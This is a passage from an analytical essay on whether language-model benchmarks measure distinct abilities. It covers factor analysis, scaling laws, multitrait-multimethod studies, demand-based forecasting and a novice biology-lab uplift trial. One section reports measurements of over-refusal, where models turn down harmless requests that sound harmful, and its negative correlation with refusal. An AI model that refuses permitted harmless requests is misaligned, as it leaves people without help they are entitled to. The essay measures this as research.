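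The general factor in this example corresponds to the total number of elements a model knows. That total correlates with the three tests at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, just as the factor does, and it would help to predict scores on a new test. But it is a count of 10,000 separate elements, none of which affects any score by more than one point, so Thomson's model contains no single cause of the kind that realists look for. Krakauer cites a similar view of human intelligence by Savi and colleagues, who regard *g* as an index that summarises a system without causing anything in it.

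In Thomson's model the elements don't affect each other. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different model in 2006, which they called mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated, but each one helps the others to grow. A child who reads more learns more words, for example, and knowing more words makes reading easier. With two abilities, their model settles at

*x*<sub>1</sub> = *K*<sub>1</sub> + *m x*<sub>2</sub>  and  *x*<sub>2</sub> = *K*<sub>2</sub> + *m x*<sub>1</sub>

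where *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the final levels, *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub> are the levels each ability would reach alone, and *m* is how much each helps the other. If *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub> are unrelated and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 2*m* / (1 + *m*²). With *m* = 0.3 this is 0.55, close to the average in Burnell and colleagues' data.

Something similar could happen in a language model if, for instance, learning to write programs made it easier to learn mathematics. We cannot tell from the scores of finished models whether it did, because a common cause, overlapping elements and mutualism can all produce the same correlations. Scores from different stages of training would be more informative. Under mutualism, the correlations should grow during training. In the simple version of Thomson's model above, they should stay about the same,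 because the overlap between the tests doesn't change.

### Release date, training data and size

One possible common cause that is easier to measure is a model's release date, since developers build each model to improve on earlier ones at almost everything. Krakauer fitted a straight line to scores against release date for each of his five core benchmarks and found that the date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance. When he compared models only by how far they scored above or below the trend, the average correlation between benchmarks dropped from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern remained.

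The correlations that remained were highest between similar benchmarks. School mathematics problems and short programming tasks correlated at 0.90, and competition mathematics and graduate-level science at 0.86. School mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at only 0.47. With 19 models, this is weak evidence for separate groups of abilities. It is still better evidence than the negative correlations, because subtracting a trend does not force the remaining correlations to be negative.

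Krakauer also mentions that developers train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. The overlap alone can't explain the correlations, because text that every model has learned equally well does not make one model score higher than another. Differences in the amount or quality of the text each model learned from could explain them. A developer who added a large library of textbooks would probably raise scores in science, law and medicine together. Similarly, factor analysis would not detect a reasoning mechanism that was identical in every model and worked equally well in all of them.

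Kearns examined size as a common cause. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. He used Open LLM Leaderboard results for 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which cover topics such as sarcasm, logical deduction and tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between the sets was 0.64. When Kearns predicted each score from the logarithm of the model's size and correlated the prediction errors, the average fell to 0.48.

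So three quarters of the average correlation remained. Some of it may still be due to scale, because models with the same number of parameters can be trained on very different amounts of text. It is also hard to say how much evidence the 4,395 models provide. They had at most 64 architectures, and Kearns removed models only if results were missing, whereas Ilić and Gignac also removed redundant ones.

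Kearns next built his "structured capabilities model", in which each capability depends partly on the language model's size, and each score depends on the capabilities plus an error specific to that benchmark. He also replaced the usual straight-line relation between capability and score with an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory. His percentages are shares of communal variance, which is the variance that all the factors together explain.

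| Relation between capability and score | Size included | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72% and 16% |
| S-shaped curve | No | 41%, 37% and 14% |
| S-shaped curve | Yes | 41%, 36% and 14% |

Kearns argues that the 72% factor is mostly a stand-in for size, and that his model removes it by treating size separately. But the factor had already split in the second row, where the model doesn't include size, and adding size then changed almost nothing. The S-shaped curve seems to have caused the split. The three factors in the third row are also about as closely related to size as the 72% factor was. Size accounts for 47% of the variation in the 72% factor, and for between 38% and 55% in each of the three that replaced it. Including size did improve the model by two standard measures that reward fit and penalise complexity, so size belongs in the analysis, but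 Kearns has not shown that the 72% factor is mostly a stand-in for it.

He also compared his model with the observational scaling laws of Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024). Ordinary scaling laws describe how language models get better at predicting text as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. Ruan and colleagues wanted to predict benchmark scores, so they reduced the results of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three principal components, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variance. They treated the components as capabilities. Within a family of models, they assumed that

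*s* = *t* log *c* + *v*

where *s* is the model's list of capabilities and *c* is the computing power used in training. The values *t* and *v* are the same for the whole family, so one family can turn computing power into capability more efficiently than another. Ruan and colleagues could then use results from weaker models to forecast how stronger ones would do on harder tasks.

Kearns objects that principal components do not account for error in individual tests. If a benchmark demands an odd answer format, models that handle the format well will appear more capable. To see whether this mattered, he left out one of the 19 question sets at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the omitted set to predict the scores of the top 20%.

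| Method | Average error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities (Kearns) | 1.16 |
| Principal components (Ruan and colleagues) | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant. Kearns's method did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but if the two methods were equally good, it would do at least that well by chance about 18% of the time. About 70% of the gap in average error comes from one set, in which models work out when a person was free to go somewhere. Both methods beat size alone by a wide margin, so a model's scores on other tests contain useful information beyond its number of parameters.

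## Whether benchmarks with different names measure different things

If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, a model's rank on one reasoning benchmark should be closer to its rank on other reasoning benchmarks than to its rank on knowledge benchmarks. This could be true even though nearly all scores rise together, because correlations can all be high and still be higher within a group than between groups. In psychology, a test that meets this requirement has convergent validity, because its scores agree with other measures of the same attribute, and discriminant validity, because they agree less with tests of different attributes.

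### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that a test can fail by correlating too strongly with tests of something else. Their classic case is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. The test's sense-of-humour section correlated at only 0.30 and 0.31 with its own sections on remembering faces and recognising mental states, but at 0.40 with a vocabulary section from a test of mental alertness. The results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate dimension.

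Campbell and Fiske also thought that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both affect the scores. To tell the two effects apart, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods. One of their examples comes from tests of mechanical and electrical facts, with questions in either words or pictures:

| | Mechanical, words | Electrical, words | Mechanical, pictures |
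|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical, words | 0.63 | | |
| Mechanical, pictures | 0.61 | 0.45 | |
| Electrical, pictures | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The correlations between tests of the same subject in different forms are 0.61 and 0.51, well above zero, which is evidence of convergence. They are also higher than those between tests that share neither subject nor form (0.49 and 0.45), though only slightly in the electrical case. But they are lower than those between tests of different subjects in the same form (0.63 and 0.64), so the use of words or pictures affected the scores more than the subject did.

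The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance in these scores, the form of the questions for just over 21%, and the subject for just over 11%. Campbell and Fiske considered the general factor uninterpretable, because it could reflect either workshop experience, which helps with both subjects, or motivation and familiarity with multiple-choice tests.

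### Reasoning and knowledge in 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this method to language models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. Benchmark authors use inconsistent terms for what they measure, so Desai and colleagues sorted the benchmarks under eleven labels, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal and bias. For example, they put GSM8K's "mathematical reasoning" and HellaSwag's "commonsense inference" under reasoning.

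The study excluded eight benchmarks before comparing the rest. On four, the best model scored too little above the median model for the ranking to mean much. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than in HELM, an earlier benchmarking project, and the models' answers suggested that format was the cause. In one of these, bAbI, the prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north", so models that followed the prompt got those questions wrong. Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52. A check based on the order of three models could easily have missed similar faults in other benchmarks.

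Desai and colleagues then correlated the model rankings for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. With summarisation excluded, pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label had the same average correlation, to two decimal places, as pairs with different labels. On average, then, an old benchmark with the same label as a new capability benchmark is no better a guide to how models will rank on it than one with a different label.

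Summarisation stood apart from the other capabilities, but this may be because of how it was scored. Both summarisation benchmarks are scored by counting the two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary, and no other benchmark in the set is scored this way.

Rankings don't show which questions each model got right, so Desai and colleagues ran a second analysis on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. They used item response theory, with the same discrimination for every item, and fitted two versions for each pair of benchmarks. One version gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They then tested both versions on held-out answers.

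The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two benchmarks measure different abilities, using a separate ability for each to predict the answers should give a higher AUC than using a single ability for both.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
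|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One knowledge and one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |

Desai and colleagues found that assuming a separate ability for each benchmark helped more with two reasoning benchmarks than with a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. They conclude that benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge" do not measure distinguishable concepts.

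That conclusion fits reasoning better than knowledge. Knowledge benchmarks had more in common with one another (0.002) than with reasoning benchmarks (0.011), as we would expect if knowledge were a distinct ability. But all four knowledge benchmarks in this analysis are multiple-choice, so they may agree because they share a format. The eight reasoning benchmarks include multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions and problems with a written answer. The narrow published margins of error also understate the uncertainty in the table's differences, because they allow for chance in the choice of questions but not in the choice of models or benchmarks.

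### The effect of answer format

Desai and colleagues tested for method effects using several bias benchmarks that score gender and race separately. If "gender bias" names one thing, a model's gender score on one benchmark should resemble its gender score on another. But gender and race scores from the same benchmark were much more alike than gender scores from different benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores that shared a benchmark than between scores that shared a target group.

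They also examined what made pairs of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks correlate. They distinguished three formats: multiple-choice, free answers that have to match a set answer, and free answers that another language model judges. In a regression on both format and label, sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275 and sharing a label had one of 0.138, so format was about twice as strong a predictor. When they distinguished only between judged answers and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and sharing a label had no positive effect.

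This comparison probably exaggerates the importance of format. In this group, every benchmark scored by a language-model judge is a refusal benchmark, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks are scored that way, so some of the effect that the regression attributes to format may be due to the label. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, does support Desai and colleagues, because it clustered with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with the rest of the refusal group. But choosing between two options is also a different task from turning down a harmful request, so even this case doesn't isolate the effect of format.

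### Bias scores that follow capability

In one item from BBQ, the social bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't settle it. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at working out what the passage implies.

Burnell and colleagues found that BBQ, a bias benchmark, grouped with reasoning in their factor analysis, and Desai and colleagues later tested this on their own data. Ignoring sign, BBQ's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

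"Reasoning" may still be the wrong new label for BBQ. The bias benchmarks often had near-zero or negative correlations with each other, so BBQ was unlikely to correlate strongly with them as a group. Reasoning benchmarks also do not separate clearly from other capability benchmarks, so BBQ accuracy may follow general capability rather than reasoning specifically. Either way, a rising BBQ score is weak evidence that a developer has reduced bias, because a more capable model would probably score higher anyway.

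The same test suggested that scores on the fairness section of another benchmark, DecodingTrust, correlate more with knowledge than with bias. The section asks models to use details such as race, gender and education to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, and penalises differences between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality might therefore score worse. This result is less convincing than the one for BBQ, because Desai and colleagues chose the hypothesis after seeing the correlation in the same data.

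A benchmark score can also mix ability with willingness to answer. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to measure hazardous knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions. Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so the model's score could not exceed 33.4%, regardless of its knowledge.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks do measure different things. Refusal benchmarks score models on refusing harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks score them on answering harmless requests that sound harmful. Models that did better on one kind tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062 for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark, the largest gain for any pair of labels. The gain was 0.021 for two refusal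 benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks.

Someone who knows a model's refusal score should therefore not assume that it also handles harmless requests well. But the two labels need not name two properties of the model. A single tendency towards caution would raise one score and lower the other, as in this invented example:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
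|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 60% |
| Moderate | 80% | 80% |
| Permissive | 60% | 95% |

Desai and colleagues note that their single-ability version cannot represent an inverse relationship like this one. They reversed the scores before comparing capability benchmarks with those for privacy and unsafe behaviour, which also had strong negative correlations. They don't mention doing so for refusal and over-refusal, so part of the 0.062 may come from the opposite directions of the scores. But caution alone would give a correlation close to −1, and the actual correlation is −0.42, so something else may also affect the scores, such as skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

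Safety benchmarks with the same label often had weakly correlated scores. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two measures of one trait fail to converge: neither measures it, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. Desai and colleagues lean towards the last explanation for many safety labels, and do not take low correlations as proof of bad benchmarks. They mention the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. Hospital staff can use the total without believing that the signs share one cause.

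The findings do not seem to depend on older models. Desai and colleagues split the sample at October 2024 and checked nine of their main results in each half. Eight held in both halves, and the ninth was in the same direction but no longer statistically clear. They did not remove the general factor before comparing labels, but they suggest doing so in future work because a strong common factor can hide smaller differences between groups of benchmarks.

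### Economic benchmarks

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, investigated whether benchmarks of paid work measure something that academic tests miss. Zhu used data on 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same tests. A configuration is a model at one setting, so the same model can appear several times with different amounts of reasoning effort. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

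Four of the twelve benchmarks are economic. GDPval compares the quality of professional work, Terminal-Bench v2.1 sets tasks on a computer's command line, τ³-Banking tests banking procedures, and τ²-Bench tests the use of software tools in conversation with a simulated customer. The other eight cover science, general knowledge, coding, long documents and instruction following.

Zhu fixed four hypotheses in advance, one of them in two parts. According to file timestamps, the plan predates the data download by 59 minutes, though Zhu deposited the plan publicly only later.

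| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% |
| That factor follows release date | Date accounts for at least 30% of its variation | 50.5% |
| Adjusting for date weakens the factor | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, so not met |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | The factor survives parallel analysis after adjustment for date | Not met |
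| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The confidence interval for the gain excludes zero, and most economic benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) |

The 74.5% is the general factor's share of the variance that three factors explain together. The rule Zhu had chosen in advance kept only one factor, which would make the share 100% by definition. Zhu, like Krakauer, adjusted for release date with a straight-line trend. The fall in the general factor's share missed the threshold by 0.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data give little indication of how much of the general factor is due to release date.

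The economic benchmarks did not form their own factor because parallel analysis, which compares the real data with random data, kept only one factor. Before date adjustment, the second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 needed to keep a second factor. This test is demanding enough to miss a real difference between groups of benchmarks. Suppose that correlations were 0.8 among the four economic benchmarks and among the other eight, but 0.6 between the two groups. The abilities behind the groups would then correlate at 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, which leaves considerable room for them to differ. The second eigenvalue would still be only 1.25, so parallel analysis would keep one factor.

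When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. A test of hard command-line tasks, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and a general knowledge quiz that penalises made-up answers also loaded most heavily on that factor. If the factor is real, "economic" describes it only loosely.

### Why several factors still predicted better

For the prediction test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factor scores computed from them. Zhu fitted each method on some of the configurations and tested it on the rest. The average accounted for 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors accounted for 80.8%. Because the scores have a variance of 1, this difference of 3.7 percentage points is the same as the 0.037 reduction in mean squared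 error.

This is consistent with the structural result, because prediction can benefit from a second dimension that is too small to pass parallel analysis. An average gives all eleven benchmarks equal weight, but three factors let the forecast give more weight to benchmarks that resemble the hidden one. Some resemble it very closely. Terminal-Bench Hard was still among the eleven when Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, as was τ²-Bench when Zhu hid τ³-Banking. The gain may therefore come partly from similar tasks and scoring rules. Zhu concedes that hiding all four economic benchmarks together would have been a sharper test.

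Three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better than the average did, with a mean gain of 0.048. One number therefore cannot capture all the structure in the full set of benchmarks, but this does not show that paid work requires a separate ability.

The result also depends on the prediction method. The 0.037 comes from ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs and keeps the weights small. Elastic net, a similar method, gave 0.036. Random forests and gradient boosting, which make predictions from many branching yes-or-no rules, gave −0.23 and −0.18, so the average was much better for them. Ridge regression is a reasonable choice because it had the lowest error with both kinds of input, but Zhu's plan did not specify the main method or a rule for choosing it.

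The reversal probably has more to do with the branching methods than with the benchmarks. The first factor alone accounted for only 11% of the variance in economic scores, so information about a model's overall level must be spread across the three factor scores. Ridge regression can recover it with one weighted sum. A branching method has to approximate that sum by splitting the models on one factor at a time, and with 96 configurations it soon has too few examples left to split. It doesn't need this approximation when it is given the average, which already combines the scores into an overall level.

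Zhu recommends that benchmark builders run both tests. If a new benchmark forms its own factor and is easier to predict from several factors than from one, that would be good evidence that it measures something new. A benchmark that passes only the prediction test shares some structure with existing benchmarks beyond the general index. In Zhu's view, one that fails both is another measure of general AI progress.

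### What a failure to separate can mean

Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks might fail to separate because one ability produces both sets of scores, or because distinct abilities rise together. Among children aged two to sixteen, for example, arm length and leg length correlate almost perfectly because older children have longer limbs. Desai and colleagues' models also varied widely in size, from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, so distinct abilities could have risen together as the models got larger.

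Suppose a model's reasoning and knowledge each combine a shared part, which grows with size and release date, and a separate part. The two separate parts are unrelated. If the shared part has nine times the variance of each separate part, the correlation between reasoning and knowledge is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Among models of the same size and date, the correlation is zero. Zhu's adjustment for date partly corrects for this, but models released on the same day can still differ greatly in size and training.

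The tests may also be too alike. All of Desai and colleagues' benchmarks use text and a single exchange. On multiple-choice questions, models had to reply with just a letter and could write at most five tokens, so ordinary models had no room to work through the law school questions under "reasoning" in writing. Answering a logic puzzle at once may have more in common with recalling a fact than with solving the puzzle step by step, so the same benchmarks might separate better if models could write out their reasoning.

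Comparing only similar models would remove much of the variation that scores on different benchmarks share, but it would leave few models to compare. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.5 between reasoning and knowledge scores would be consistent with either a very strong relationship or none.

Campbell and Fiske thought discrimination was harder to establish than convergence. Agreement between two clearly different methods is enough to show some convergence, but a trait that differs from two others might still be the same as a third. Even if reasoning turned out to be distinct from knowledge, researchers would still have to compare it with reading comprehension and instruction following.

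## How well ability estimates predict new tasks and real work

Two capability labels may still be useful if they predict what a model will do next, even when nobody can separate them statistically. Psychologists say a test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with an outcome people care about for its own sake (the criterion). When the outcome comes later, such as first-year grades after an admissions test, they call this predictive validity.

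Forecasts are also evidence about what a label stands for. If a model's success carries over to a different kind of task, there must be a reason that a summary of past results leaves out, though it could be almost anything. Kevin's record at his own auction house would predict his next sale there very well, but a sale in another city, where every vase was new to him, would better test whether he can spot forgeries. Similarly, an accurate forecast of a model's performance is stronger evidence of a general ability when the new tasks are less like the old ones.

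People are not good at making such forecasts from general impressions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) cites an exercise in which people did only marginally better than chance at guessing which questions GPT-4 would get right. The paper's own method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), does considerably better.

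### Rating questions and models on the same scales

An average score gives the same forecast for every question. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of a set of AIME problems, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this figure does not help predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy. They instead rate how much of each ability a question demands, then estimate how much of that ability a model has.

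The 18 rubrics each describe one kind of demand at levels from 0 to "5 or more", with three example questions per level. Eleven cover cognitive demands such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five cover branches of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. For example, a question with ten easy additions, all of which must be right, has more volume than a question with one but needs no more skill with numbers. A nineteenth figure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

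At level *l*, a group of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. Each level therefore multiplies the group size by ten, as on Romero and colleagues' scale. At level 3 the group is 1,000 people, which means roughly 3 people in 1,000 could answer the question.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. Five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they agreed. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

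To measure a model's ability in natural science, for instance, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than natural science. They plot the model's success rate at each level of natural-science demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which was 4.3 for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. That model answered 62% of these questions correctly. Adding more level-5 questions would lower that percentage but barely move the curve. The estimate also does not depend on which other models were tested, unlike estimates from item response theory and factor analysis.

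Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their ability estimates still depend on how the demands are correlated in their collection of questions. For example, a question with a natural science demand of 4 may also have a logical reasoning demand of 4. A model that knows a lot of chemistry but reasons badly would fail many such questions and so get a low ability estimate for natural science. If the testers replaced them with questions that were equally hard on chemistry but easy on logic, its estimate would rise.

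### One medical question

One example is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated the question's demands as 5 for applied science (which includes medicine), 4 for natural science, 3 for logical reasoning and 2 for quantitative reasoning. It rated five other demands 0, including modelling other minds.

Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on all 18 scales. The paper's simplest prediction method puts each ability and the matching demand into the item response formula, with a discrimination of 1, to get a chance of success.

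| Demand | Level | Ability minus demand | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | 5 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Natural science | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Modelling other minds | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |

The method then takes the geometric mean of the 18 chances together with the chance of guessing correctly. For a question with four options, the result would be 0.76.

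This forecast seems too high for a model that probably lacks the medical knowledge. The average is high because the question makes few other demands, and the model meets those easily. Even if its applied science ability were 0, the forecast would only fall to 0.62. Zhou and colleagues explain their approach with a simpler case, in which a system's second ability is 2 and the task demands 4, so they can predict failure and attribute it to that ability. That reasoning treats each ability as necessary, whereas the averaging formula lets the other abilities make up for a weak one.

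Their main predictor is a random forest, one of the branching methods that Zhu also tried, rather than the formula. They train a separate forest for each AI model, using the 19 ratings of each question and whether the model answered it correctly, but not the model's ability profile. The forest can learn that a high demand for medical knowledge is enough to make the model fail.

### Forecasts on familiar and new tasks

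Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models, from Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. They compared their predictor with two others that work from the text of a question. One represents the question by averaging numerical codes for the meanings of its words. The other is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they trained to predict whether another model would answer the question correctly.

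They measured the AUC, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing, and the calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts and results. For example, if a model solves 77% of the questions given an 80% forecast, the gap for that group is 0.03. The figures below are from the 2025 preprint and are averaged over the 15 models, with better models weighted more heavily.

| Predictor | Questions from familiar tasks | Tasks left out of training | Whole benchmarks left out |
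|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | AUC 0.84, error 0.01 | AUC 0.81, error 0.02 | AUC 0.75, error 0.04 |
| Word meanings | AUC 0.81, error 0.03 | AUC 0.74, error 0.05 | AUC 0.48, error 0.11 |
| Trained Llama model | AUC 0.84, error 0.04 | AUC 0.79, error 0.08 | AUC 0.69, error 0.12 |

The *Nature* version has almost identical figures for the demand ratings. On familiar tasks, predictors that use the ratings distinguish successes from failures no better than the trained Llama model does, but their forecasts are closer to the actual success rates. Once the ratings exist, training such a predictor for one model takes 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama model.

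The right-hand column is the most informative about ability. The predictor based on word meanings had probably learned which subjects a model does well on in particular benchmarks, which was no help on a new benchmark. The predictor based on demand ratings also lost accuracy, but it still ranked a right answer above a wrong one about three times in four. Someone who thinks capability labels only summarise behaviour has no explanation for this, since that predictor had seen no results from the new benchmark.

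The forecasts declined most for models that reason at length before answering. On new benchmarks, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very difficult questions, because a predictor can't learn where a model starts to fail if the model rarely fails. This problem would presumably be worse for the models of late 2026. The new benchmarks were also written tests with checkable answers, drawn largely from AI conferences in 2024, so good forecasts on them do not show that the method would predict performance over a month of office work.

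### What reasoning benchmarks demand

The demand ratings can also explain why different benchmarks lead people to opposite conclusions about whether a model can reason. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 scored nearly perfectly on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. It solved 61.8% of the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13.3% of the hard half.

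Zhou and colleagues rated both halves of OlymMATH. Most of the easy problems were around level 3 for logical and quantitative reasoning, while more of the hard ones were at level 4 and a few at level 5. They say that the model's ability lies in this range, where a small rise in demand causes the largest fall in its score. A much stronger or weaker model might lose fewer than 10 points. On this account, neither half of the benchmark alone measures how much reasoning a model can do, which is the useful thing to know.

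They found other benchmarks whose names suggest more than the questions require. Developers often cite MATH500 as evidence of reasoning, but most of its problems are at levels 2 and 3 and also need knowledge of formal mathematics. A high score is therefore evidence of middling reasoning. A Chinese civil service exam that is supposed to test logical reasoning also demands a lot on almost every other scale. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time have such a narrow range of difficulty that they can hardly distinguish good models from each other.

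RIMO, another set of olympiad problems, has one version that requires a numerical answer and another that requires a proof. Models do worse on the proofs, which the RIMO paper attributes to weak mathematical reasoning. According to the ratings, however, the proofs need only moderately more reasoning but considerably more skill at expressing ideas. The two versions are also graded differently. The ratings rely on GPT-4o's judgement of what a question requires, but they are more specific than the benchmark's name, and anyone who doubts a rating can check the rubric and the question.

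### Explaining success or redescribing difficulty

When a model fails a question with a logic demand of 5, the rating may explain the failure, or it may only be a more detailed way of saying that the question is hard. GPT-4o rated the questions by reading them, without seeing which ones a model got wrong, so the evidence for the explanation is not circular. But the rubrics define their levels partly by how few people could answer, so a high level may mean little more than "hard for people".

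Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o for one overall difficulty rating from 1 to 5 and using that rating as the only input to a random forest. They also tried subsets of their own ratings.

| Ratings given to the predictor | AUC on familiar tasks | AUC on new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.64 |
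| The other 16 ratings | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.75 |

They answer that the full set predicts substantially better than a single rating of overall difficulty, and that it also identifies what a model lacks. This reply is strong for familiar tasks but weaker for new benchmarks, where the single rating provides about four fifths of the improvement over guessing. (The supplement's captions appear to swap the results for new tasks and new benchmarks, but the single rating scores about 0.70 on both.) For two of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the single rating predicted results on new benchmarks slightly better than the preprint's full predictor did. Much of what carries over to an unfamiliar test may therefore be general difficulty.

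The averaging formula from the medical example tests the ability profiles more directly, because it uses them. Its best version had an AUC of 0.76, only a little above the 0.73 for overall difficulty. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the formula, which is not trained to combine the abilities. Still, the paper's best forecasts are evidence that task demands predict success, and only indirect evidence that a model has 18 separate amounts of ability. Six ratings also predict almost as well as nineteen, which is another reason to doubt that it does, although Zhou and colleagues found that the most useful ratings differ between families of models.

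The differences between models give more support to the second half of their answer. Ability on the knowledge scales mostly rose with model size. Models that write out their reasoning had higher abilities in logic, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information. They also did better at modelling other minds, but only about 300 questions tested that. A single difficulty rating could not have separated these two patterns. A developer could use them to choose a larger model for a quiz and a reasoning model for a logic problem.

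Zhou and colleagues go further and call their explanations causal, because one can ask what would happen if a demand were lower or an ability higher. But their data show which questions models fail, and those questions differ in many ways at once. A tester could test the causal claim for the medical question by adding the relevant medical facts to the prompt and changing nothing else. If the model then succeeded, its lack of knowledge would be a good explanation of the earlier failure. The label would then be explanatory in the dispositional sense, because it would identify a condition under which the model succeeds. The test would not show what happens inside the model when it uses the facts.

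### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some real-world outcomes depend on the user as well as the model. Leading language models have outscored experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. This worries biosecurity researchers, because such a model might help an untrained person do dangerous work. However, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) points out that the benchmarks do not test whether novices can get expert-level advice out of a model, or use it during a long and complicated task.

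Hong and colleagues therefore ran a randomised controlled trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Together, the tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their design in advance, and they describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind.

Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The trial gives no sign that the models helped people finish the whole sequence, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better.

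Because so few people finished, the individual tasks are more informative. Hong and colleagues pooled them in an analysis they added after seeing the data, and estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range, given the data and the statistical model. A modest benefit is the most plausible result, but access might have more than doubled the success rate or reduced it by about a quarter.

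The benchmark label "better than experts at troubleshooting" could still be true of a model's written answers even if a novice using the model fails because his hands are unsteady, he doesn't notice that his cells are dying, or he asks the wrong question. The internet group also had plenty of good advice, so the trial measured only what the models added to it.

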